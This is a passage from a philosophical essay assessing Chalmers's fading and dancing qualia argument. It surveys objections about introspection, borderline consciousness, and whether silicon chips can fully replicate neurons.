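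This is a little unfair to Chalmers. He argues that Joe's false statements need an explanation that Robot's don't, because Joe is conscious and thinking clearly. That argument doesn't require anyone to trust what Joe says.

Schwitzgebel describes how someone could lose an experience without noticing. Suppose, for simplicity, that the brain has an introspection module. To find out whether the person is seeing red, the module queries the occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that processes vision, and bases its judgement on the signal that comes back. Now surgeons replace the occipital lobe with chips and leave the module alone. Chalmers stipulates that the chips return exactly the signal the neurons would have returned, so the module still judges "red" whether or not any experience of red remains. Anyone who thinks silicon chips can't produce experience should therefore expect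 Joe, the subject of Chalmers's thought experiment, to judge that he is experiencing red when he isn't.

He compares this with looking at a tree fifty feet away. A person with good eyesight can tell that the tree is green. If somebody replaces it with a red tree and installs a device that converts its red light to green, she will call the red tree green, but this doesn't show that her eyesight is poor.

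Schwitzgebel admits that the module is a crude simplification, but he thinks a realistic account of introspection would lead to the same result. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he calls gradual replacement "exactly the sort of case where introspection should fail."

The cartoon assumes that an experience and the judgement about it are separate, with a signal running between them. Some philosophers deny this and hold that genuine introspection can't be mistaken. Their view seems to help Chalmers, but Schwitzgebel replies that the question then becomes whether Joe is introspecting at all or merely producing the words. Someone who says Robot only appears to introspect can say the same about Joe.

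This is harder to believe about Joe than about Robot. Joe feels a mild twinge, attends to it, and describes it as a throbbing headache. If that isn't introspection, then a conscious man has lost all access to his own mind but still reasons as well as before, which is very close to what Chalmers found implausible. The sceptic would do better to say that Joe introspects but gets it wrong, since the cartoon at least explains how he could make that mistake.

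### The Chip Test

Udell and Schwitzgebel were criticising the philosopher Susan Schneider's practical proposal for using gradual replacement to test whether a material can support consciousness. Schneider (2016) sets her example in 2045, when a company replaces parts of ageing brains with microchips. Surgeons replace a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness while the patient is awake, and the patient checks whether anything is missing, such as a piece of the visual field. Schneider thinks a patient who had lost something would probably notice.

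She says that if engineers tried for years and every chip caused this kind of loss, perhaps we should conclude that the material doesn't give rise to consciousness. If the chips work, the material can support consciousness in the right setting. But an AI made from it might still lack the right organisation, so passing the test wouldn't show that the AI was conscious.

Joe can't complain, because his chips do exactly what his neurons did. Schneider is interested in real devices, which she thinks probably won't function exactly like what they replace, so her patient may well be able to complain.

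But a complaint wouldn't by itself show that silicon can't support experience. The patient can complain only if the rest of the brain receives different signals than before, which means the chip isn't doing the neurons' job. The fault could be in the chip's design rather than its material. Schneider partly allows for this by waiting until years of engineering have failed before drawing a conclusion. Those failures would be strong evidence against silicon if experience helped to produce the signals, because a chip without experience could then never send the right ones. If experience plays no such part, engineers could build a chip that imitated the neurons perfectly, and the patient would be satisfied whether or not the chip supported experience.

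A commenter on Schneider's reply added that a chip might have experience that the patient isn't aware of. In that case, even a permanent gap in the patient's visual field wouldn't show that the chip had no experience. Schwitzgebel agreed, though he didn't think this invalidated her test.

Satisfied patients are the bigger problem, because a chip might convince them that they still had an experience they had lost. Schneider calls such devices "sham qualia chips". She thinks that fooling someone about their vision would take a great deal of deliberate effort. Researchers would presumably try to make a genuine substitute first, and if they settled for a sham, everyone would know. She proposes, not very seriously, a global ban on sham chips to protect democracy.

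Udell and Schwitzgebel think this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. An engineer who wants a chip to replace a brain region will copy the signals the region sends, including those used in introspection. If the region normally supports the feeling of thirst, the patient with the chip will sincerely say she is still thirsty. So anyone who worried before the test that silicon could imitate a brain without feeling anything should still worry after it. Udell and Schwitzgebel do see a more modest use for the test, as a check on whether the chips reproduce the brain's inner workings or only its outward behaviour.

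### Patients who deny that they are blind

The closest real case to Joe is Anton's syndrome, the denial of one's own blindness. Strokes that damage both occipital lobes can blind a person whose eyes are healthy, and a few of these patients insist that they can see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied that she had lost her sight, and invented descriptions of her surroundings. According to *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, such patients may make excuses or even put themselves in danger to prove that they can see.

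Chalmers replies that Joe, unlike these patients, is rational. A clinical case gives him some support. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct* describes a 57-year-old man whose strokes five years earlier had damaged both occipital lobes and left him able to perceive only light. He didn't deny his loss of sight at the time, and developed Anton's syndrome only after a further stroke. So for a patient to deny blindness caused by brain damage, something else has to go wrong as well.

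Nobody knows why people with Anton's syndrome don't realise they are blind. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests that the usual cause is injury to the parietal lobe's white matter, the fibres that carry signals between brain regions. If that is right, these patients may reason fairly well about most things but be cut off from the information that they can't see. Such a disconnection wouldn't support Chalmers's suggestion that they might believe just anything.

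Still, a patient who keeps walking into furniture has good evidence that she can't see, and a rational person would take it seriously. She can go on believing that she sees only if her thinking is faulty in some way. Joe has no such evidence, because he names colours correctly and finds his way to his seat. Everything that could affect his judgement supports the belief that he sees vividly. He could be wrong without any fault in his thinking, so his rationality is weak evidence that he is right.

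Chalmers's reply begs the question against someone who doubts that silicon can support experience. He calls Joe's cognitive mechanisms "unimpaired" because they function as well as the original person's. But Schwitzgebel quotes Ned Block's view, from a 2023 book, that Joe has a "pathology" of a kind that makes introspection unreliable. If experience depends on neurons, then removing the neurons that supported Joe's experience has damaged him, even if the chips pass on the signals perfectly. Chalmers can call him unimpaired only by assuming that introspection works properly whenever its functional organisation is intact, and the sceptic has no reason to grant that.

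The patients aren't necessarily a precedent for Joe. Schwitzgebel agrees with Block that familiar cases provide no precedent for such massive unreliability. Doctors can establish that a patient doesn't see, but not that she has no visual experience. If she is vividly imagining the ward around her, she is roughly right about her experience even though she is wrong about the ward.

### Remembering the colour of the apple

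The case of the man with the switch is harder for a sceptic to explain than Joe's, because the change is sudden and he is looking straight at it. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, gives much the same answer to both. If the signal that reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same, Schwitzgebel finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real difference.

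Another objection is that to notice an apple has changed colour, a person has to remember how it looked before and compare that with how it looks now. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) accuse Chalmers of confusing a change in experience with an experience of change. Two people can have different experiences, one seeing red and the other blue, without either of them experiencing the difference.

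Van Heuveln and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has a silicon duplicate of his visual cortex and a switch between the two. The whole system is "CarboBob" when the original cortex is connected and "SiliBob" when the duplicate is. CarboBob sees a red apple, and after someone flips the switch, SiliBob sees a blue one. Chalmers's argument works only if SiliBob should experience this as a change, and they say Chalmers never shows why SiliBob should. They don't insist that CarboBob and SiliBob are two people, since there is no agreed way of counting individuals in such a case. Keeping the replaced part small, as Chalmers does, is therefore not enough to answer them.

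They go on to argue that SiliBob wouldn't experience a change, because his brain has no stored copy of CarboBob's red to look up. Chalmers thinks that experiences accompany physical states rather than being physical states, so a brain can't store an experience as such. Van Heuveln and colleagues propose that remembering a colour means reconstructing it, using some of the same mechanisms that were active when the person saw it. In Bob's case, those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, which is now silicon. SiliBob therefore sees a blue apple and remembers it as blue, so as far as he can tell it has always been blue.

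They also point out that SiliBob is in the same physical state as he would be if the silicon cortex had been connected all along, in which case he would have noticed no change. If experience depends on the system's present state, he can't notice a change now either.

Chalmers would accept that conclusion, because he too says that the man with the switch notices nothing. But he can't believe that experience could change so much without the man noticing. The memory argument makes this easier to believe because it requires a smaller mistake. SiliBob is wrong only about the past, and people often misremember colours. He is right about what he is seeing and about how it compares with what he seems to remember.

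This works only if the replaced circuit also supplies the remembered colour. If surgeons could leave the mechanisms of memory alone, SiliBob would see blue, remember red, and judge that the two matched, which is as strange as anything in the original argument. Chalmers could also make his case without relying on memory. The visual cortex on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so surgeons could install the switch on one side only. If silicon produces blue, half of the apple would then look blue while the other half looked red, and the man would say that it was red all over. A sceptic can still explain his mistake by saying that introspection receives the same signals as before, but the point about memory adds little to that explanation.

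Van Heuveln and colleagues offer another thought experiment, in which each flip of the switch destroys Bob's whole brain and creates a copy in the other material. The new brain could have existed without any predecessor, so it has no access to what its predecessor felt. This thought experiment is less persuasive because it removes the large part of the brain that Chalmers was careful to leave in place.

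Schwitzgebel compares the switch case to someone who looks at a patch of maroon, blinks, and then sees a very slightly different maroon without noticing, because colour concepts and colour memory aren't fine enough to register the difference. He accepts that the difference in the switch case is far larger, but says that the man would likewise have no concept or memory suited to tracking it. The comparison isn't close, because people do have concepts that distinguish red from blue, and these normally work very well.

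A different objection is that the man might notice after all. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides supposes that brains are partly random, so two circuits with the same organisation could drift into different states and send slightly different signals. Each sequence of signals would seem normal on its own, but rapid switching between them might not, just as a video that alternates frames from two slightly different videos can look wrong when neither original does. This could well happen, but it wouldn't be evidence about silicon, since switching between two noisy circuits made of neurons would cause the same disturbance.

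### What change blindness shows

In a typical experiment on change blindness, two versions of a photograph alternate with a brief blank between them. A large object appears in only one version, yet viewers can search for a long time before they spot it. This supports the distinction van Heuveln and colleagues draw, because viewers can have different experiences one after the other without noticing that they differ. To notice the difference, they also have to compare the experiences, and the blank disrupts that comparison.

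The experiments don't show that the viewers were wrong about what they were experiencing at any moment. They may never have experienced the missing object in any detail, in which case their experience changed much less than the photograph did. The viewers also see the change once they look in the right place, and the man with the switch is already looking there. So change blindness makes his failure to notice a little less surprising, but his failure isn't a case of change blindness.

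### How anyone knows they aren't Joe

Chalmers's best defence is that the sceptic's view casts doubt on everyone's self-knowledge. If Joe, whose reasoning is sound and who has checked as carefully as anyone could, can mistake a faint twinge for a throbbing headache, then anyone with a headache may be making the same mistake. Chalmers compares the idea of unnoticed changes in experience to the idea that the world began five minutes ago. Nobody can refute either one, but we don't take the five-minute idea seriously, and he thinks we should treat unnoticed changes the same way.

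Schwitzgebel accepts that introspection can reliably reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape near the centre of the visual field. Joe and the man with the switch are wrong about experiences of this kind, but introspection can still be reliable in ordinary conditions. Eyesight is too, even though somebody could install a device that turns red light green. Most people's neurons are still in place, so they needn't doubt their own introspection because they doubt Joe's.

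However, someone who suspects there is a device in front of the tree can walk round it and look. Nobody can check their own experience this way, because their only evidence that their introspective signals match it comes from introspection. If an animal with the right signals and no experience would have survived just as well, evolution can't have ensured the match either. The sceptic has to suppose that the laws of nature happen to give neurons the experiences their signals indicate, and that these laws don't extend to chips sending the same signals.

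She can suppose this without contradicting herself, and Chalmers is in a similar position, because he can't check from outside that organisational invariance is a law of nature. But under his law, judgement and experience agree in everyone with the same organisation, whatever they are made of, while under hers they agree in neurons and disagree in silicon. His law is simpler, which should give an undecided person some reason to prefer it. That is much weaker than the claim that Joe is unbelievable. Someone who suspects that nature isn't so simple can explain in advance why Joe would be wrong about his experience and never find out.

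Someone can reject the argument and still think that silicon brains could be conscious. Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers's conclusion and defends something similar on grounds that don't depend on trusting the introspection of a half-replaced brain. He and Jeremy Pober imagine a universe with at least a thousand species that plan, cooperate and use language as flexibly as people do, but are built in very different ways. If only humans among them were conscious, we would be suspiciously special, as if we lived at the exact centre of the universe.

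## Does consciousness end at a sharp point?

Chalmers rejects two possibilities, that experience disappears suddenly and that it fades. Both require a definite answer, at every step, to whether the person feels anything. If some steps have no definite answer, then perhaps there is no single neuron whose replacement ends experience, and nobody has to be in Joe's position.

### How a man goes bald

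Suppose a man with a full head of hair loses one hair at a time. By the end he is bald, but it seems wrong to say that losing any one hair made him bald. For a while he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Philosophers call him a borderline case, and they call a word with borderline cases vague. Not every description is vague. For example, "equal to 4" is not, because even 3.999 definitely isn't equal to 4.

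Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is. Many say that when a man is borderline bald, the sentence "he is bald" is neither true nor false. Supervaluationists explain this by considering all the acceptable ways of making the word precise, which they call sharpenings. Suppose there were only three, on which a man counts as bald if he has fewer than 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 hairs. A man with 5,000 hairs is bald on all three, so it is true that he is bald. A man with 15,000 is bald on only two, so it is neither true nor false that he is bald, though on some versions of the theory it is true to a degree. If a man with a full head of hair loses it one hair at a time, no single loss takes him from not bald to bald on all three sharpenings. But each sharpening has a cutoff, so the sentence "there is some hair whose loss made him bald" is true. Epistemicists say that one particular hair does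 make the difference, but nobody can know which.

A person with borderline consciousness would be neither definitely feeling something nor definitely feeling nothing. This is different from having an experience with vague content. Someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing an exact number of speckles, and someone who has just woken up may not know where he is, but both are definitely having an experience.

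### The case for borderline experience

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, starts from four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He thinks the first two views mostly postpone the problem. A panpsychist who thinks single electrons are conscious still has to say which combinations of particles are. If all of them are, the number of conscious systems that each particle in a person's body belongs to would have about 10<sup>79</sup> digits. An eliminativist denies that phenomenal consciousness exists, but presumably still wants a word for what distinguishes an awake person from a stone, which raises the question of whether that word has borderline cases.

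The remaining possibilities are that consciousness ends at a sharp line or that it has borderline cases. Most scientific theories connect consciousness with something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. Schwitzgebel sees no reason in any of these theories to choose one exact amount as the minimum for consciousness. A sharp line could still exist on a continuous scale, just as being exactly 4 is a sharp property even though numbers vary continuously. But no particular amount of information sharing seems special enough to mark where consciousness begins.

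Someone who believes in a sharp line might compare consciousness to water, which cools gradually and then suddenly freezes. Schwitzgebel replies that many properties of water change together when it freezes. One can then cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. As people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, different brain functions often change at different times rather than all at once. If consciousness switched on or off while everything else changed slowly, it would seem to have little effect on what people think or do. He also points out that even freezing takes time, so a close enough look would reveal intermediate states.

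This reply is weaker against someone who thinks Robot feels nothing, because they already accept that experience can disappear without affecting anything else.

The sharp change might also be very small. Someone's visual field could shrink to a grey dot and then disappear. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because having one penny is definitely different from having no money, even though a penny buys almost nothing. He objects that it is hard to think of a creature with so little experience. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it has visual experience at all, it presumably sees more than a dot. The view is even less plausible in the replacement series, where someone near the end would experience only a grey dot while describing a whole basketball game, making him a more extreme version of Joe.

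### Why it seems impossible to imagine

Many people who accept all this still can't make sense of the conclusion. Schwitzgebel once had the same trouble. In his blog post *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), he says he can picture someone gradually going bald, or a bottle hanging so far out of a backpack that it is vague whether it is inside. But he couldn't understand how it could be vague whether a creature has experience. A snail with half an experience would seem to have an experience already. Simon's *Vagueness and Zombies* (2016) compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it glows at all.

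Two philosophers have turned this intuition into an argument. Michael Antony says that to understand a vague word, a person must be able to conceive of a series that runs from clear cases to clear non-cases as some feature gradually changes. For "bald" the feature is the amount of hair. Antony finds no such feature for "conscious". He rules out having a point of view, because anything with a point of view is already conscious, and the structure of the brain, because the ordinary concept of consciousness leaves open whether consciousness is physical. In his earlier paper *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), he argues that if the concept is both sharp and correct, then the common versions of functionalism, of dualism and of the theory that experiences are brain states are all false, because they tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties.

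Simon thinks Antony's requirement is too weak as Antony states it and perhaps too strong as he intends it. Simon proposes that every borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, someone told that a man is 5 feet 10 inches can see why he is borderline tall in some settings. Simon also relies on the claim that zombies, which are physical duplicates of people with no experience, are conceivable. If they are, then for any physical description of a creature, we can conceive of something that fits it and definitely feels nothing, so no physical description can show that a creature is borderline conscious. Describing the creature's experience doesn't help, because a description of someone slowly falling asleep is compatible with a sharp cut-off that he doesn't notice.

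Schwitzgebel now thinks that people who try to imagine borderline consciousness are asking for something impossible. They want to know what it would be like to be in such a state, but there is nothing it is definitely like. He compares this to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald ones, which would fail even in a room full of borderline cases.

This seems right, and it means that failing to imagine borderline consciousness is poor evidence against it, because people would fail to imagine it from the inside whether or not it existed. A review of Michael Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that imagining an experience from the inside means putting oneself in a state resembling it. Even a successful attempt to imagine a borderline experience would then be only borderline conscious.

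Simon's argument doesn't depend on imagining anything from the inside, so it needs a different answer. If zombies are conceivable, physical descriptions can't show that a creature is definitely conscious either. People are still sure that there are clear cases of consciousness, because they have experiences of their own. Nobody could become sure of a borderline case that way, so if such cases exist, we should expect to have no convincing description of one. Schwitzgebel also suggests that people may have only a partial grasp of what consciousness is. In 1500, people could use the words "gold" and "alive" well, but they might have guessed that gold shaded gradually into lead and that life had a sharp boundary, when the reverse is closer to the truth.

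Tye used to think that consciousness was vague, but in his 2021 book he argues that borderline consciousness is inconceivable. He also argues that any complex physical basis for consciousness would have borderline cases. To reconcile these claims, he proposes that all the basic particles of matter have a simple, contentless feature called consciousness*, which has no borderline cases. On his view, people are conscious because this feature passes from their particles to mental states that are ready to guide thought and action. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a state is ready to guide action. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that an exact point at which consciousness* passes to the whole would therefore be as arbitrary as the ones Tye rejects in other theories, but that without an exact point, human and animal consciousness can have borderline cases.

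### A way between sudden and fading

If borderline consciousness is possible, someone who thinks Robot feels nothing has a new answer to Chalmers. Mogensen (2025) develops this answer in detail in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. He starts from a biological theory on which consciousness is a kind of brain activity, just as water is liquid H<sub>2</sub>O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. On this theory, a silicon copy of that activity wouldn't be conscious, because it wouldn't be brain activity.

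He illustrates the idea with a bronze statue of Aristotle. The philosopher's admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time, and keep the shape the same. At some point it becomes indefinite whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Mogensen thinks something similar happens to the experience of the basketball game:

1. The original person's vivid experience of the game is a pattern of activity across his whole brain.
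2. Any noticeably different experience, such as seeing pale pink uniforms, would be a different pattern of brain activity.
3. The chips preserve the original pattern, so no different pattern ever replaces it.
4. It is vague how much of a system has to be neural tissue for its activity to count as brain activity. After enough replacements, it is therefore indefinite whether the original pattern of brain activity is still there.
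5. So it is indefinite whether the person in the middle has the original vivid experience, and definite that he has no other experience.
6. After still more replacements, he definitely has no experience.

On this account, nobody in the series has faded experiences. Suppose one sharpening of "brain" requires at least 40 percent neural tissue and another requires at least 60 percent. If half of Joe's brain is silicon, then on the first sharpening he has the full vivid experience and describes it correctly. On the second he has no experience at all, like Robot. Neither sharpening makes him a conscious person who is badly wrong about what he feels.

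Joe will still insist, wrongly, that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't think this should worry anyone, because Chalmers bases his trust in introspection on what people have observed, and nobody has observed enough borderline conscious people to know how well they judge their own experience.

The same answer seems to work against the version of the switch argument in which silicon produces no experience. Flipping the switch would make it slightly more or less definite that the person has his usual experience, without giving him a new one to notice. This answer wouldn't help if silicon changed his experience of red to one of blue. Mogensen concentrates on the fading argument, which he says Chalmers now considers the stronger of the two.

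### If there is a last neuron after all

Epistemicists believe that every vague word has a hidden boundary, so they have to say that a change to some particular neuron ends the experience. Supervaluationists also have to accept that there is such a neuron, though they deny that it is any neuron in particular. Mogensen argues that this would be less strange than it sounds.

He imagines writing a sentence about a man's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time until nothing appears on the page. The writing gets fainter, but the sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow for as long as it can be read. In the same way, whatever carries an experience might deteriorate while the experience continues to present bright red uniforms. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly attend to the blue of the sky. Joe would therefore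 find it very hard to notice the carrier's deterioration, and his description of the game could be accurate right up to the end.

Chalmers worries that a switch could make experience blink in and out. Mogensen replies that some researchers take seriously the possibility that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps because we would not be conscious during them.

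Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) defend sudden disappearance with an equation in which experience collapses after a tiny physical change. They let *H* stand for how vivid an experience is and let *L* depend on the number of active neurons. Vividness then changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>.

Vividness is steady when the right-hand side of the equation is zero. When *L* is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, that level drops smoothly to about 0.71. Below −0.25 the only steady level is 0, so losing one more neuron can extinguish the experience. A smooth law can therefore produce a jump in the level at which a system settles. But Mogensen points out that the example gives no positive reason to think experience obeys such a law, and that *H* still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 on its way down. For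 a while, however short, the person would have the faded experience that the model was meant to avoid.

Mogensen's own account of a last neuron has a problem too. On this account, any hidden boundary that determines whether Joe has a headache is the boundary of what counts as brain activity. Merricks found it incredible that one atom in a finger could determine whether someone is conscious, and it is about as hard to believe that a headache could depend on whether a half-silicon organ still counts as a brain. Most people think that whether someone is in pain is a further fact, unlike whether a man is bald, which depends only on his hairs and what we choose to call him.

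Mogensen would reply that this comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks that consciousness is brain activity already has reason to think that consciousness is vague. He is right that Chalmers can't simply assume otherwise. But someone undecided about biological theories might see this implication as a reason to doubt them.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

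Mogensen's argument also depends on the claim that no different experience ever replaces the original. This is plausible if the surgeons replace neurons at random. But they could replace every neuron that carries visual information and leave the others alone. The patient would then presumably lose his visual experience but still hear the crowd. He would be definitely conscious and would sincerely report seeing red and yellow uniforms, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds unbelievable.

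To avoid this, Mogensen assumes what he calls neural holism, the view that the neurons that carry sound support an experience of sound only as part of a pattern of brain activity that brings together everything the person is experiencing. If the whole pattern counts as brain activity, the patient has the whole original experience, including the visual part; otherwise, he neither sees nor hears anything.

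One objection is that people with a damaged visual cortex go blind but can still hear. Mogensen answers that their remaining neurons belong to a different pattern, one without visual information. The chips in the patient's visual cortex still supply that information, so his overall pattern stays the same.

Neural holism implies, surprisingly for a biological theory, that a patient with a completely silicon visual cortex definitely sees if the visual neurons are a small enough part of the brain for the whole still to count definitely as a brain. Someone who doubts that silicon can support experience because it lacks the chemistry of neurons would probably expect the patient to go blind. To use Mogensen's answer, this person would have to accept that silicon can do what visual neurons do as long as there is enough living tissue elsewhere.

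Mogensen supports neural holism with the more general view that each part of a person's total experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. This view could explain why a person's experiences are unified. Chalmers accepts it with some qualifications, so it is awkward for him to object at this point.

Others can object more easily. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues that local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience without involving the rest of the brain. If so, neural holism is false. But people may then have visual experiences that they can't report, which casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption that they can judge their own experience accurately. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers's argument faces a problem whether or not holism is true, though he allows that someone might reject holism for reasons that don't affect introspection. In an earlier version,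 the 2024 working paper *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, he called the reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his response, which still seems correct. Ned Block, perhaps the best-known defender of a biological theory, favours an account much like Lamme's, so he can't use Mogensen's answer and has to doubt Joe's introspection instead.

### Ignition

Theories of consciousness also differ about what happens when an ordinary perception becomes conscious. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for uses such as memory, speech and planning. Supporters often describe this as an "ignition", in which a signal crosses a threshold and quickly spreads through much of the brain. If ignition is all-or-none, people should either see a faint stimulus or miss it, whereas graded accounts predict intermediate cases. Integrated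 information theory, by contrast, implies that every experience has definite borders.

Psychologists can study this by briefly showing people an image and then covering it with another, called a mask. Schwitzgebel notes that most people consciously see an image shown for 200 milliseconds before the mask. On the standard view, they usually don't consciously see one shown for 30 milliseconds, although it may still affect what they do later. At durations in between, people are often unsure whether there was an image.

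Schwitzgebel also cites several experiments, from 2005 to 2021, as evidence that people's responses and brain activity sometimes fall between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns. The most recent is reported in Sy, Miao, Marois and Tong's *Conscious Perception Can Be Both Graded and Discrete*. If they are right, ignition may be typical but not universal. Schwitzgebel argues only that sudden transitions don't always occur, and he doesn't dispute that they are common. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he says that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes and not to others. He calls such cases "half-ignitions" and thinks they might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

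But intermediate results don't establish borderline consciousness. A person who isn't sure whether she saw an image may have had a faint but definite experience of it, a borderline experience, or none, and she might give the same answer in each case. All-or-none results wouldn't rule out borderline consciousness either, because even a rapid ignition takes time, and the experience may not begin at a definite moment during it.

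Ignition also can't mark the point where experience ends as chips replace neurons. The chips send the same signals the neurons did, so a perception that triggers ignition in the original brain will also trigger it in Robot's. If global workspace theory is correct and ignition is enough for consciousness, then Robot is conscious and consciousness doesn't end anywhere in the series. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main developers, says he sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant brain architecture couldn't be conscious.

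## Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

Every version of the replacement argument so far assumes that a chip can send the same signals as the neuron it replaces. Several philosophers and neuroscientists doubt this. If they are right, the surgeons would change how the brain works as well as what it is made of. A patient whose experience was fading might then notice and say so, so the series would not have to include anyone like Joe.

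### What neurons do besides firing

The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that many kinds of activity besides spikes, the all-or-nothing electrical pulses that neurons fire, have turned out to be crucial to how brains work. She concludes that neuroscience no longer supports the simple picture in which a neuron just adds up the signals it receives and sometimes fires. On that picture, a chip that worked out when to fire would do the neuron's whole job.

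Some signals don't arrive at a synapse, the junction where one neuron normally affects another. Nitric oxide, for example, passes freely through cell membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes this example from Cao and says that a silicon substitute would have to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Other signals, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, act over large areas of the brain.

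Neurons also keep rebuilding themselves. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) summarises Cao's view that a substitute would have to keep altering its own connections and respond to many different chemicals, with a sensitivity that varies from place to place and depends on its history. Cao counts a neuron's internal changes as part of its output, because they affect how it responds next time. A chip that matched a neuron's spikes perfectly at first could therefore send the wrong ones later if it didn't change as the neuron would have.

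Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a cell alive, also affects when a neuron fires. Seth cites research by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen. A chip doesn't need this protection, but other neurons receive those spikes too. To fire at the same moments as the neuron it replaces, the chip would have to simulate that neuron's metabolism.

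A neuron's electrical activity can also influence neighbouring neurons without passing through a synapse, an effect called ephaptic coupling. A chip that sent perfect signals down its wires could still produce the wrong electric field. Campero and colleagues describe work from Earl Miller's laboratory in which the neurons that maintain a single memory vary from one trial to the next. Miller concludes that the pattern of the electric field stays stable. Campero and colleagues also note that the exact timing of spikes, not just their number, may matter in some cases, such as smell.

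Chalmers anticipated part of this, saying that if glia contribute to the brain's processing, the surgeons should replace them too. They do seem to contribute, since Cao reports that astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. But each addition gives the chips more to do. Cao points out that simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Simulating all the relevant chemistry might be possible in theory but physically impossible in the time and space a brain has.

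Cao thinks brains are like this because of how they evolved. Engineers usually give each part of a machine one job, but evolution reuses whatever is already there, so the processes that carry information became entangled with the ones that keep cells alive. Seth gives an example of the same thing happening in silicon. Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on room temperature. Thompson tried to fix the temperature problem by evolving his circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

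### How close is close enough?

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate is confused. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, or two processes are slightly less synchronised, he says it makes no sense to ask whether the copy is still functionally "the same", because functional similarity comes in degrees. As surgeons replace more neurons, small differences will accumulate in the brain and in the person's behaviour. He sees no reason to assume that experience would stay the same, and says it might change "first a little, then a lot".

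He makes the same objection to the switch between neural and silicon circuits. An observer with good enough instruments could tell which circuit was in control, whatever the person notices from the inside.

Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy. A neuron may respond a little differently each time it gets the same input, so its responses fall within a band. A chip only has to stay inside that band, because the neuron could have produced any response there. For cognitive capacities, Chalmers says, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Godfrey-Smith replies that this considers only one response at a time. A neuron's activity changes how it responds afterwards, and over a long period those changes compound.

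They do, but that alone is no reason to expect fading. If the noise in a person's brain had been different last month, its neurons would be in a slightly different state today, and nobody thinks the person's experience would be fainter. Small errors in the chips also don't explain how Joe could be so wrong. If he sincerely describes the vivid red uniforms, but a few milliseconds late, a faded experience is just as puzzling. The objection helps the sceptic only if the chips' errors would disrupt what Joe thinks and says.

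Cao and Godfrey-Smith have given good reasons to think that a complete silicon brain would go wrong somewhere. How badly it would go wrong depends on how much error a brain can tolerate, which we can't determine just by listing biological details. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who points out that living systems keep working despite constant disturbance from inside and outside. The patterns that matter may therefore be coarser than the activity of individual cells. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, but has doubts about copying everything a brain does in ordinary life.

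### What Chalmers can keep

Even if the objection succeeds and no arrangement of chips can do what neurons do, Chalmers can keep organisational invariance. No silicon system would then have the brain's organisation, so none could be a counterexample to the principle. Cao's argument is about whether different materials can realise that organisation, and she says it is compatible with organisational invariance.

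With this reply, Chalmers gives up any conclusion about actual machines. The replacement argument was interesting largely because it seemed to show that a silicon brain would be conscious. If chips can't do everything a neuron does, he can say only that a silicon brain would be conscious if one could exist. He would also have no argument that a less faithful copy lacks experience, because the principle covers only isomorphs.

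The principle also becomes less interesting as the relevant level of organisation becomes finer. Chalmers thought the level of individual neurons would probably be fine enough to determine how a person is disposed to behave. If Cao is right, isomorphs may also have to match in their ion channels and diffusing chemicals. Such isomorphs would be nearly physical duplicates, and few people doubt that physical duplicates have the same experiences.

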